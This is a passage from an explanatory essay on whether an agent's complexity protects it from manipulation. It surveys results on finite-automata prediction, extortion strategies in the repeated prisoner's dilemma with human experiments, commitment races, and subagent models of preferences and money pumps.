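His predictor starts by playing n random moves, which all match the agent's with probability 1/2ⁿ. If they do, the agent must have returned to an earlier state during those n rounds, because it has only n states. The predictor then guesses how far back the repetition began, which succeeds with probability at least 1/n, and replays its moves from that point forever. If either guess fails, it tries again with new random moves. It needs to succeed only once, though for n = 20 only about one attempt in 21 million does.

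Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, found no sudden drop in the agent's average payoff around 2ⁿ. With about 2.001ⁿ states, the predictor brings that average to −1 in the limit, while with 1.999ⁿ the average stays above −1 but close to it. For games with more moves, the base of the exponential is the number of moves available to whichever side has fewer. A predictor of that size is sufficient whatever the payoffs are, and for some payoffs no significantly smaller predictor is enough.

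For predictors well below the threshold there is an exact answer only if the agent ignores its opponent. Peretz (2013), in *Learning Cycle Length Through Finite Automata*, treated this case as a problem of data compression. A predictor that can't store the agent's whole list stores an approximation of it, and loses the rounds in which the approximation is wrong. With 2ᴿⁿ states, where R is between 0 and 1, the smallest share of errors d that it can guarantee satisfies, for large n,

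−d log₂ d − (1 − d) log₂(1 − d) = 1 − R.

The agent wins 1 in those rounds and loses 1 in the others, so its average payoff is 2d − 1.

| Predictor's memory, as a share of n bits | Share of moves it gets wrong | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 32% | −0.37 |
| 25% | 21% | −0.57 |
| 50% | 11% | −0.78 |
| 75% | 4% | −0.92 |
| 100% | 0% | −1 |

A predictor with a tenth of the memory it would need for perfect prediction already wins more than a third of the maximum gain, so an agent shouldn't rely on being slightly too complex for its adversary. Neyman writes in *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata (Extended Abstract)* that letting the predictor flip coins during play doesn't change the results for agents that ignore their opponents. His work with Spencer leaves open the intermediate values for agents that react to the predictor.

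Prediction also takes time, but not much. Neyman and Spencer cite Neyman and Okada (2000), *Two-person repeated games with finite automata*, for the result that a predictor with unlimited memory succeeds once the number of rounds grows faster than n log n. This is because the predictor can keep a list of all automata that fit the moves so far and predict the move most of them would play next. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half the list, so a predictor that starts with 2 × 10⁵⁹ automata can be wrong at most 197 times. Simulating every automaton on the list takes an enormous amount of computation, but the theorems measure only memory and rounds.

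### When the adversary knows the machine

All of this protection depends on the predictor not knowing which automaton the agent drew. Once it knows, the number of states it needs falls from about 2ⁿ to n. The size of the drop depends on which facts the predictor has learned. The table applies Makarov's proofs for several cases to an agent with 20 states.

| What the predictor's designer knows | States the predictor needs |
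|---|---|
| The whole automaton and its start state | 20 are enough |
| The whole automaton but not its start state | 400 are enough |
| That the agent moves round a ring while it loses, but not its moves | At least 1,047,540 |
| Only the number of states | At least 1,047,540 |

Hiding the start state barely helps the agent. In Makarov's numerical tests with one to four states, n states were enough for the adversary even when the start state was unknown, though he had no explanation for this and warned that the pattern might not continue. Knowing how the agent moves round the ring doesn't help the adversary much either, whereas knowing its list of moves does.

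The agent needs secrecy unless the predictor is much smaller than it is. Neyman proved that some fixed list of n moves holds a predictor with m states close to the value of the game, even if everyone knows the list, provided m log m is small compared with n. A public automaton is therefore safe from much smaller opponents but not from equally large ones. A hidden automaton, if large enough, is safe even from opponents whose size is any fixed power of its own.

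Ben-Porath's theorem requires fairly little secrecy. The predictor may know the agent's size and that it drew its list by flipping coins. Only the result of the draw has to stay hidden, like a key. Saltzer and Schroeder apply the same idea to protection mechanisms in their principle of open design, under which a mechanism should depend only on attackers lacking the key, not on their being ignorant of how it works.

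Real agents seldom meet even this condition, because their designers do not draw them at random from all possible designs. *On finite strategy sets for finitely repeated zero-sum games* (2003) finds that an agent that can choose at random among only K strategies can play optimally with strategies that ignore the opponent. K matters a great deal because, by Ben-Porath's method, a predictor needs at most n states for each n-state design on its list. If a company sells a million-state agent in 1,000 versions, a predictor with a billion states, or 30 bits of memory, can beat all of them. If the agent could be any million-state automaton, the predictor would need about a million bits.

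An adversary can also learn an agent's inner workings all at once, when someone publishes its code, sells a copy of it, or prints out its plans. The extra states then make the adversary's task almost no harder. A later section describes a similar reversal in AI models whose reasoning an adversary can see.

### Diagonalization

*Diagonalization* (habryka, 2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes the same danger less formally. In its scenario, an agent faces a "strictly more competent" adversary who can predict with little effort everything the agent will do, including its reactions to the adversary's own moves. The adversary can then treat the agent like any other part of the environment and look for the action that leads to the best result once the agent has responded. habryka calls this diagonalizing against the agent.

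The term comes from Cantor's diagonal argument, which constructs a number that differs from every number on a given list. Similarly, an adversary who can simulate an agent can find out which situations the agent has prepared for and then create a different one. habryka traced the usage to a 2012 post by Vladimir Nesov, apparently *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*. Only one side can have this advantage. In matching pennies, if the agent and the predictor could each foresee the other's move perfectly, the predictor would always choose the same side as the agent and the agent would always choose the opposite side, which is impossible.

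In practice the adversary has to get information about the agent's internal workings and build a model of it. Then it has to query the model for predictions. Finally, it has to find inputs that reliably produce the behaviour it wants. habryka proposes a defence for each step:

- An agent can remove adversaries from its surroundings, so that they have less opportunity to observe it and build a model.
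- It can behave erratically, so that they need many more queries to learn what it is likely to do.
- It can stop listening to the channels that outsiders control most easily, so that they have to search harder for an input that works.

Ben-Porath's agent combines the last two defences by playing a random list of moves and ignoring what the predictor does. Neither defence hurts its results in matching pennies, but both can in other settings, since an agent that ignores its messages or acts at random will usually do its job badly.

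The automata results mostly concern the modelling step. They show that this step can account for nearly all of the predictor's required size, because a predictor that starts with a correct model needs only n states. In matching pennies, though, the search for inputs is trivial, because anyone who knows the agent's next move also knows the winning reply. For other agents, the search can be the hardest part even when the design is public. A server may publish all its code and store only a scrambled form of each password, produced by a function that nobody knows how to reverse. An attacker can then predict the server's response to any password they try without knowing which one will let them in. This kind of complexity protects an agent even when its design is public, and the automata theorems do not measure it.

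habryka calls the fit between the model and reality "pretty messy". The model contains only the agent and its adversary, so it leaves out allies such as independent auditors, who are often the best source of help. It also treats the conflict as zero-sum, and so has nothing to say about how an agent could do better at its own aims, for example by learning to reason more carefully.

### How far the theorems apply

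In matching pennies, an agent needs a long list of moves only because the rules forbid it to flip coins after the game has started. Neyman pointed out that the two-player zero-sum version of the problem becomes trivial if automata may randomise during play. An agent with a single state that flips a fair coin each round breaks even on average against a predictor of any size. If an agent has a good source of randomness and loses nothing by acting randomly, making it more complex is an inefficient way to make it unpredictable.

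Flipping coins is not always enough for a finite automaton to play well. In the Big Match, one player watches while the other chooses left or right each round. While the watcher waits, he earns 1 for each left and 0 for each right. He may stop the game at any time, and then receives a fixed payoff forever, 0 if the other player chose left in that final round and 1 if he chose right. The value of the game is ½, but Neyman noted that no finite automaton, even one that flips coins, can guarantee the watcher close to that. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) studies how much memory near-optimal play takes in games of this type, where the situation changes as the players act.

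The Big Match also shows that the exponential bound does not hold in every game. Neyman reports a 1989 result by Mor Amitai that, when both players use deterministic automata, a watcher whose size is only polynomial in the other player's can raise the value from ½ to 1. In matching pennies the predictor has to be right round after round, but in the Big Match a watcher who correctly predicts a single "right" and stops there has won for good. Many attempts at manipulation are more like the Big Match, because the adversary needs the agent to transfer the money or hand over the password only once. In these cases the 2ⁿ bound probably greatly overstates how large the adversary must be.

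Most real conflicts are not zero-sum. Ben-Porath showed that for two-player games in general, if neither player's automaton is exponentially larger than the other's, the equilibrium outcomes are, in the limit, all the feasible ones that give each player at least what it can guarantee itself. The agent therefore gets at least that minimum in equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't determine how much more it will get. An agent may even gain from being easy to predict when its opponents want to cooperate.

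The theorems also don't cover how well the agent does at other tasks. An agent that repeats a random list of moves breaks even at matching pennies, but it would control a heater badly because its moves don't depend on the temperature.

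## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Unlike in matching pennies, an adversary in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can gain without predicting the agent's moves, because an agent that learns from its results will adjust to whatever the adversary rewards. In this section, complexity means memory, the number of past rounds a strategy uses to choose its next move.

In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each scores 3, and if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. If the same two players meet repeatedly, each can make cooperation worthwhile for the other by cooperating in return.

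A strategy that depends only on the previous round consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of that round. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) lists several well-known ones. With the outcomes in the order "both cooperated", "only the other player defected", "only I defected", "both defected", tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), since it copies the other player's last move. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift is (1, 0, 0, 1), since it repeats its own move after scoring 3 or 5 and changes it after scoring 0 or 1.

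### Forcing an unequal split

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player with one round of memory can choose its four probabilities so that, whatever the other player does,

own score − 1 = k × (other's score − 1),

where the scores are long-run averages. They call strategies that force a linear relation of this kind zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant that equals zero in their proof. The strategy is extortionate if k is greater than 1, because the player then takes k times as much as the other of everything above the score for mutual defection.

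The table shows their example for k = 3. A player's surplus is its score minus 1. The last column gives the extortioner's probability of cooperating in the next round, with 1 subtracted if it has just cooperated.

| Previous round | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × agent's surplus | Extortioner's probability of cooperating next | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
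| Only the agent defected | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change is always 1/26 of the number in the second column. Over a long game, the extortioner's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling, so the changes average out to zero. The second column must also average zero, which is the relation for k = 3. This argument holds however the agent plays. In a game of any finite length, the expected total of the second column is within 26 points of zero.

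The agent can choose only where on the line the two scores fall. If it always defects, both players score 1. If it cooperates at random half the time, the extortioner scores 2.56 and the agent 1.52. The agent does best by always cooperating. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds, which gives the agent 1.91 and the extortioner 3.73.

The extortioner can demand only so much, because the agent needs some reason to cooperate. With k = 10, the best scores are 4.13 for the extortioner and 1.31 for the agent. As k grows further, these scores approach 4.33 and 1, and an agent that scores 1 gains nothing by cooperating.

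Press and Dyson also found strategies that fix the other player's average score at any value from 1 to 3. For instance, a player that cooperates with probabilities (3/4, 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) holds the other's average to exactly 2, whatever the other does. No player can fix its own score in this way. By switching slowly between such strategies, an adversary could reward an agent for any habit the adversary chose, such as an arbitrary pattern in the agent's last 1,000 moves.

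Extortion is a borderline case of manipulation, because the agent is still pursuing its own ends as well as the extortioner's rule allows. Rewarding an arbitrary habit is a clearer case, because the agent mistakes the reward for a fact about its environment when the adversary chose the reward to produce that habit.

### Longer memory against a fixed opponent

Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory gives an agent no advantage against an opponent whose fixed strategy uses only the previous round. Even a strategy that uses the last 1,000 rounds earns both players exactly what some strategy with one round of memory would.

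The proof works by averaging the agent's behavior over its longer memory. Suppose that after mutual cooperation the agent usually cooperates again but defects if it sees a certain pattern in the last 1,000 rounds, and that it cooperates in 90% of such cases overall. The opponent's next move depends only on the last round, so the rest of the pattern doesn't affect it. A simpler agent could choose at random, cooperating with probability 0.9 after mutual cooperation and matching the original agent's cooperation rate after each of the other three outcomes. Each combination of moves would come up as often as before, so both players' scores would be the same.

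Changing strategy quickly doesn't help either. Press and Dyson showed that if the agent varies its probabilities from move to move, the result is the same as if it had used some set of four fixed probabilities.

The lemma doesn't show that a short memory is safe, since an agent that always cooperates remembers nothing and scores 0 against one that always defects. It also doesn't cover how an agent finds its best one-round strategy, which may take a long record of play. And it holds only if the opponent's strategy is fixed. If the extortioner sometimes reviews the agent's record and changes its own probabilities, the agent can influence it with a pattern of play spread over many rounds.

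The equivalent one-round strategy depends on the opponent, so an agent that meets several opponents may benefit from remembering more. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, tested this with 152 random pairs of one-round opponents. For each pair, they searched by computer for the best one-round strategy and for the best version of a strategy that also uses the opponent's first two moves. The longer-memory strategy never did worse and often did better, probably because the opening moves help the agent tell which opponent it is facing, whereas a one-round strategy has to treat both alike.

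In a larger set of 1,000 pairs, Glynatsi and Knight found that the best strategy with one round of memory was often far from extortionate. The opponents were fixed and drawn at random, so the experiment shows that memory helps an agent do well against a mix of opponents, but doesn't test whether memory protects it against an adversary.

### Learners and refusers

Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of agent that an extortioner might face. An "evolutionary" player adjusts its strategy to raise its own score without considering the other player's score or strategy. A player with a theory of mind takes into account that the other player might respond to its actions by changing strategy.

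An evolutionary player can learn to accept the extortioner's terms in small steps, each of which raises its own score. Suppose the agent has been defecting every round against the k = 3 strategy, and both score 1. If the agent cooperates once, it loses 1 point in that round, but the extortioner will cooperate in the next round with probability 7/26. If the extortioner does cooperate and the agent has gone back to defecting, the extortioner continues to cooperate with probability 1/2 each round. The agent scores 5 points instead of 1 in each round that the extortioner cooperates, for an expected gain of 28/13, or about 2.15 points. After subtracting the point it lost, the agent gains about 1.15 points. It therefore learns to cooperate a little more, and the extortioner gains three times as much from the change as the agent does.

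Press and Dyson simulated agents that repeatedly made small changes to their strategies to raise their scores against an extortioner with k = 5. All of the agents ended up cooperating fully, which gave the extortioner a score of 3.94 and the agent 1.59. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens.

A player with a theory of mind faces a situation resembling the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. When k = 3, an agent that refuses to cooperate loses 0.91 points per round and deprives the extortioner of 2.73. An extortioner that wants points may then offer better terms. But if it has fixed its strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", refusing only lowers both players' scores. Theory of mind therefore helps the agent only if the extortioner is paying attention and can change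 its strategy.

### Rules that make extortion unprofitable

An agent can also fix its own strategy and leave the extortioner to adapt. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call a strategy unbending if an extortioner gets its highest score against it by offering a fair split. Their formal definition requires that the extortioner's score fall whenever k rises, and that neither player's score depend on the extortioner's other free setting (1/26 in the table above), which scales the changes in its probabilities without affecting k.

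A rule with one round of memory can meet both conditions. In *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023), Chen and Fu show that the unbending strategies include a "generous" kind of zero-determinant strategy. One example cooperates with probabilities (1, 2/11, 1, 4/11). It forces the relation

3 − own score = 3 × (3 − other's score),

so whenever play falls short of mutual cooperation, the generous player loses three times as much as its opponent. If the opponent is an extortioner, both relations have to hold at once. Solving them together gives the extortioner

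3 − 2(k − 1)/(3k − 1),

which falls as k rises. An extortioner that demands k = 3 gets 2.5, while a fair one gets 3. Always defecting is no better for it, since that earns 2.23.

*Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2024) studies another unbending rule, PSO Gambler. A machine-learning search produced it, but the rule consists of only four numbers, roughly (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12). The table gives the extortioner's score against each rule, calculated from the payoffs and probabilities.

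| Extortion factor k | Agent always cooperates | Generous rule | PSO Gambler | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.60 | 1.99 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.50 | 1.91 | 2.36 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 2.43 | 1.86 | 2.47 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.38 | 1.84 | 2.56 |

Chen and Fu also give Win-Stay, Lose-Shift as an example of an unbending strategy, but at these payoffs it isn't one, since the extortioner's score rises with k. It qualifies only in games where the two scores from a one-sided defection add up to less than twice the score for mutual defection. Here the first figure is 5 and the second is 2. Tit-for-tat narrowly misses the definition but is a harsher deterrent than any rule in the table. It equalises the two players' scores, and under the relation that an extortioner enforces, the scores can be equal only if both are 1. Two extortioners also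 score 1 each against each other, which is one reason why extortion tends to do badly in evolving populations.

Unbending rules can also steer learners that aren't extortioners. In their second paper, Chen and Fu considered a simpler game in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. The learner could choose any probability of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and any probability of cooperating after it defected. Against one class of unbending rules, the learner does best by always cooperating after the other player cooperates, provided b is at least 1.62 times c.

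Against an extortioner that never changes, the generous rule earns 1.5 per round when k = 3, while giving in would earn 1.91. Following the rule is better than giving in only if the extortioner adapts or knows the rule before choosing k. More generally, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well across all the settings.

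### Extortion experiments with people

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 German students each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without being told what they were playing against. Some programs were extortionate and others generous. Full cooperation was the most profitable choice against both kinds, but the students cooperated in only 34% of rounds against extortioners, compared with 68% against generous programs. The extortioners earned more than their human opponents but less than the generous programs. A student who cooperated 10 percentage points less against the strongest extortioner gave up about €0.011 per round and cost the program €0.029.

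Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the earlier students had needed more time and had hoped for fairness from an opponent who might have been a person. They recruited 256 students in China and put 32 in each of eight conditions. The program was either extortionate (k = 3) or generous, the game lasted at least 60 or at least 500 rounds, and the students either knew or didn't know that their opponent was a fixed computer program.

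Extortion earned more than generosity only when the game was long and the students knew about the program. Under those conditions, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program averaged 2.26. The students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100, and the extortioner averaged 3.13 points in the last 60. When the students did not know about the program, generosity earned more in both short and long games, and cooperation with the extortioner declined over the long game.

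This fits Press and Dyson's distinction quite well, because refusing makes little sense against a program that cannot respond. But people may also care less about being treated unfairly by a machine. Wang and colleagues explain part of the effect this way, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses data from an experiment with extortionate and generous programs, also casts doubt on whether selfish learning alone explains how people adapt.

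In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) had 102 German biology students play each other in 51 pairs for 49 rounds, with payoffs of €0.50, €0.30, €0.10 and nothing. Fifteen pairs had no prize for beating the partner. In 18 pairs, one randomly chosen player could win €10 by earning at least 10% more than the other, and in the remaining 18 either player could.

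Without the prize, players cooperated in 55% of rounds and earned €0.231 per round. With it, cooperation fell to 35% in both groups and earnings to about €0.19. Some of the players who won the prize behaved much like extortioners. Their partners sometimes defected in protest, but these players did not become more cooperative in the last 19 rounds. The protests cost them money, and they came out ahead only because of the prize. Refusing to cooperate is therefore a weak defence against an adversary who mainly wants something outside the game. The evidence for extortion is weaker here than in the computer experiments, because Becks and Milinski identified likely extortioners partly by whether they had won, and say that the behaviour was not strictly extortion in Press and Dyson's sense.

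D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, used a different game, in which only the second player can gain by exploiting the first. The second player does this by cooperating just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the first. Players met a new partner each round. In one treatment, with 27 second players, first players saw what their new partner had done in the previous round. In the other, with 29 second players, they saw how often their new partner had cooperated so far.

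First players were easier to exploit when they had more information about the second player. When they saw only the second player's last move, they usually punished a defection, so cheating occasionally didn't help, and no second player averaged more than 4, the score for mutual cooperation. When they saw the second player's overall cooperation rate, they could tell that a partner who defected a quarter of the time was still worth cooperating with, and they tolerated the defections. Ten of the 29 second players then averaged more than 4. In a version where everyone submitted a strategy in advance, 17 did, and the most common strategy was to cooperate 75% of the time.

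Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, found that extortion also emerged readily when players differed in strategic power.

### Responsiveness and complexity

In these results, an agent's vulnerability depends much more on how it responds to incentives than on how much it remembers. An agent that always cooperates and one that always defects both need no memory, but an extortioner can fully exploit the first and gains nothing from the second. The generous rule remembers only one round, and an extortioner cannot get it to change. A learner that remembers 1,000 rounds but maximizes only its own score does as badly against a fixed extortioner as one that remembers a single round.

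The same is true outside the game. A large insurance company with a policy of never paying ransoms is complex but hard to extort, at least while the policy holds. If a short program lowers its price whenever sales fall, a big customer can easily push the price down by withholding orders, even though the program is simple.

Complexity can still affect responsiveness. An agent needs some complexity to work out whether its opponent is watching and might give way, and this can help it refuse when refusal would work. The same ability can also let it recognize that the opponent will never give way, and an agent that cares only about its score will then yield.

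### Commitment races

Kokotajlo's 2019 post *The Commitment Races Problem* describes the general form of this problem. Agents that choose by weighing consequences have a reason to commit before their rivals do, because a rival that learns of the commitment will find it best to adapt. The strategies above are an example. In the table, the extortioner uses k = 3 or plays fair with tit-for-tat, and the agent either always cooperates or follows the generous rule. Each cell gives the extortioner's score first.

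| | Agent always cooperates | Agent follows the generous rule |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion, k = 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.50, 1.50 |
| Fair play | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |

If the agent learns that the extortioner has committed to k = 3, the agent's best reply is to cooperate every round, which earns it an average of 1.91 per round. If the extortioner first learns that the agent has committed to the generous rule, the extortioner's best reply is to play fair, and both score 3. Each side therefore wants to commit first and make sure the other finds out. The extortioner would have less reason to make its demand if the agent had already committed or could not find out about the extortioner's commitment.

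Better foresight could make this worse. An agent that can predict a rival's commitment may yield before the rival has made it, and a rival that knows this has even more reason to become the kind of player that would make the demand. The agent could avoid this by deciding in advance how to answer extortion and keeping to that decision whatever it learns later. But it would have to commit before knowing much about its rivals, and may choose badly. If both sides commit in haste, they can end up in the top right cell of the table, where each scores less than it would under fair play.

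## An agent made of subagents with different goals

The players in the prisoner's dilemma each had a single score to raise. An agent can also be made of subagents, which are components with goals of their own. In a company, for example, the sales department wants revenue and the legal department wants to avoid lawsuits, and some theories of the mind describe a person similarly. In this section, complexity means the number of subagents. Disagreement among them could give an outsider something to exploit, or it could mean that at least one subagent objects to any bad deal.

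### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off even though the agent accepts each one. Suppose a diner prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom, anchovy to pepperoni, and mushroom to anchovy, and will pay a penny for each improvement. A trader can swap the diner's mushroom pizza for pepperoni, the pepperoni for anchovy, and the anchovy for mushroom. The diner is back to mushroom with three fewer pennies, and the trader can start again.

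Decision theorists use the money pump to test whether an agent is exploitable, since the trader needs to know only the diner's preferences and doesn't have to lie or threaten. People who argue from money pumps usually conclude that an agent nobody can exploit must act as if it maximises a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent wants more. Nobody can pump such an agent, because each trade it wants to make raises this number, so a series of those trades can't return the number to where it began.

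A group can fail the test even if all its members pass. Say three people share a pizza, decide by majority vote, and rank the toppings like this, from best to worst:

- Ann: mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy
- Ben: pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom
- Cat: anchovy, mushroom, pepperoni

An agent made of three subagents, Ann, Ben and Cat, decides by majority vote. Ben and Cat will vote to swap mushroom for anchovy, Ann and Ben to swap anchovy for pepperoni, and Ann and Cat to swap pepperoni for mushroom. A trader can charge for each swap and return the group to the topping it started with, even though each member's own ranking is consistent. Condorcet described such voting cycles in the eighteenth century. In this case, the agent is easier to exploit than any one of its subagents.

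### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Wentworth (2019) showed in *Why Subagents?* that a committee avoids this problem if every member has to approve each change. His example is an agent that likes plain cheese pizza least and pizza with both pepperoni and mushroom most, but won't swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. Economists call such preferences incomplete because they leave some pairs of options unranked. This differs from indifference, since an indifferent agent would accept either swap without getting anything extra.

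We can describe this agent as a committee of two, in which one member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushroom. No ordinary utility function describes it.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member's utility | Mushroom member's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Each member approves a trade unless it lowers that member's utility. Trading cheese for any other pizza lowers neither member's utility, so both approve. Trading pepperoni for mushroom lowers the first member's utility from 1 to 0, so that member vetoes it, and the second member vetoes the reverse trade.

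Nobody can pump this committee as long as its members also care about money. If a series of trades left the committee with its original pizza and less money, every member would be worse off than at the start. That can't happen, because the committee never approves a trade that makes any member worse off. The argument works for any number of members with any other goals.

Wentworth also argued the converse, that if an agent's preferences over a finite set of options contain no cycles, some committee with vetoes has exactly the same preferences. The smallest such committee has as many members as the order dimension of the preferences. This is the smallest number of scales on which the options can be placed so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first is higher on at least one scale and lower on none.

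Preferences that rank every option have order dimension 1, and those in the pizza example have order dimension 2. If the agent would welcome any of ten toppings but never trade one for another, there are 1,024 possible pizzas, but a committee of ten members is enough to represent its preferences. The order dimension therefore depends on how many separate conflicts the preferences contain rather than on how many options there are. Adding a member with a veto can rule out trades but never allow new ones, so a larger committee is harder to persuade to make any trade, good or bad.

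Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. It is hard to exploit, but in general it has no utility function, because what it buys depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders, which depends on past trading. The traders won't vote to redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between one distribution and another.

The theorem describes an agent's choices, not its machinery. A single program with a list of permitted swaps could behave just like the committee, so an adversary can't use the theorem to find the entry points. Wentworth also left open whether the result extends to choices under uncertainty. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, had already proved a related result. If completeness is dropped from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty, a set of expected utilities, rather than a single one, represents any preferences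 that satisfy the remaining axioms. Each expected utility could count as a committee member, though there may be infinitely many.

### What members gain by making contracts

A committee with vetoes never accepts a sure loss, but it can miss a sure gain. The main disagreement in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* is over whether real systems also miss sure gains. One speaker expects only that real systems can't be money-pumped, while the other expects a market of competent traders to take sure gains as well.

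Wentworth later changed his mind after discussions with Nate Soares. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the members of such a committee gain by contracting with each other until the committee acts as a single utility maximiser. In its example, John and David share a pizza, and both rank sausage first and cheese last. In between, John ranks pepperoni, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David ranks anchovy, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They receive several offers to swap their pizza for a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new pizza.

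John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they might both gain if they agreed to give up their vetoes. David could lose from this deal if it reduces the chance of anchovy too much. Wentworth and Lorell therefore have each veto lapse at random, with probabilities that keep the overall chance of anchovy the same.

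For example, suppose John and David start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the four pizzas they don't have. John gives up his veto for certain, while David gives up his with probability 2/3, decided by a draw before the first offer. The table shows the resulting probabilities.

| Final pizza | Both keep their vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 6.3% | 1.6% |
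| Anchovy | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Pepperoni | 21.9% | 26.6% |
| Sausage | 57.8% | 57.8% |

The contract shifts nearly 5 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni and changes nothing else, so both men are better off. If David always gave up his veto, the chance of anchovy would fall to 10.9%.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that the same trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of those two. If there is no such trio, a utility function can describe the agent's preferences by treating unranked options as ties. They conclude that only utility maximisers have no reason to make further contracts.

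### Objections to the contract argument

Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as intuitive rather than rigorous, and they list several of its assumptions:

- John and David ignore the future when they vote on a trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. This is strange behaviour for people, but it makes more sense if a designer or evolution fixes an agent's preferences in advance.
- They hold the same beliefs about which offers are coming. Otherwise there may be no probabilities that suit both of them, although they could then bet with each other or buy insurance.
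- The value of each pizza doesn't change as time runs out or news arrives. If it does, the contract needs rules for adjusting to the change.
- The bargaining doesn't break down.

The members must also keep to the contract once they know the result of the draw, when one of them may regret signing it.

Most economists believe that real markets do not act like a single utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell reply that if they don't, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts. But the contracts may be missing because they would cost more to write and enforce than they would bring in. In that case, real committees could stay divided for a long time.

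In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that the argument only covers agents that judge one trade at a time. He proposed an agent that compares whole sequences of trades. It would reject a sequence if another available one was at least as good for every subagent and better for at least one, and choose arbitrarily among the rest. If John and David know that taking anchovy now will let them swap it for pepperoni later, they will take it without needing a general ranking of anchovy and mushroom. If they don't know about the later offer, they won't realise they have missed anything, so they will have no reason to change their preferences.

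Wentworth replied that an agent may not know which offers will come when it plans ahead. Thornley answered that the agent could estimate the probabilities of those offers and apply the same rule to the resulting gambles.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) supports Thornley with theorems about agents that compare whole plans, discard those strictly worse than another, and choose freely among the rest. Under fairly general conditions, such an agent neither accepts a sure loss nor misses a sure gain, even though its preferences stay incomplete. A commenter on the paper objects that once the agent has chosen a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete.

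Petersen gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water, so it picks one arbitrarily and heads for it. Petersen considers this harmless because either choice was open to the mule at the start. But an adversary who waits until the mule sets off can predict the rest of its route as easily as if it had always preferred the one it picked.

Thornley and Petersen make the stronger case that incomplete preferences don't force an agent to miss gains, since an agent that plans well can avoid missing them. But subagents that judge each trade separately have a reason to make contracts, and those contracts affect how easily an outsider can manipulate the agent. Before signing a contract, John could block any trade from mushroom to anchovy. Afterwards he can't, so the pair makes better use of honest offers but is less protected against dishonest ones.

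### Influence that the pump test misses

The money-pump test assumes that the trader makes honest offers and that the agent's preferences stay fixed. It also counts an agent as exploited only if the agent ends up worse off by its own standards, so it does not detect an adversary who steers the agent among options the agent does not rank against each other.

A committee whose members have vetoes can't be money-pumped, but someone who controls the order of the offers can sometimes choose what it ends up with. Wentworth's two-member committee, for instance, starts with cheese pizza. If it is offered pepperoni before mushroom, it takes the pepperoni and keeps it until someone offers both toppings. A pepperoni seller can therefore get the business by arriving first, even though no trade leaves either member worse off. An agent that ranked the two toppings would end up with its favourite in either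 order, as long as it received both offers.

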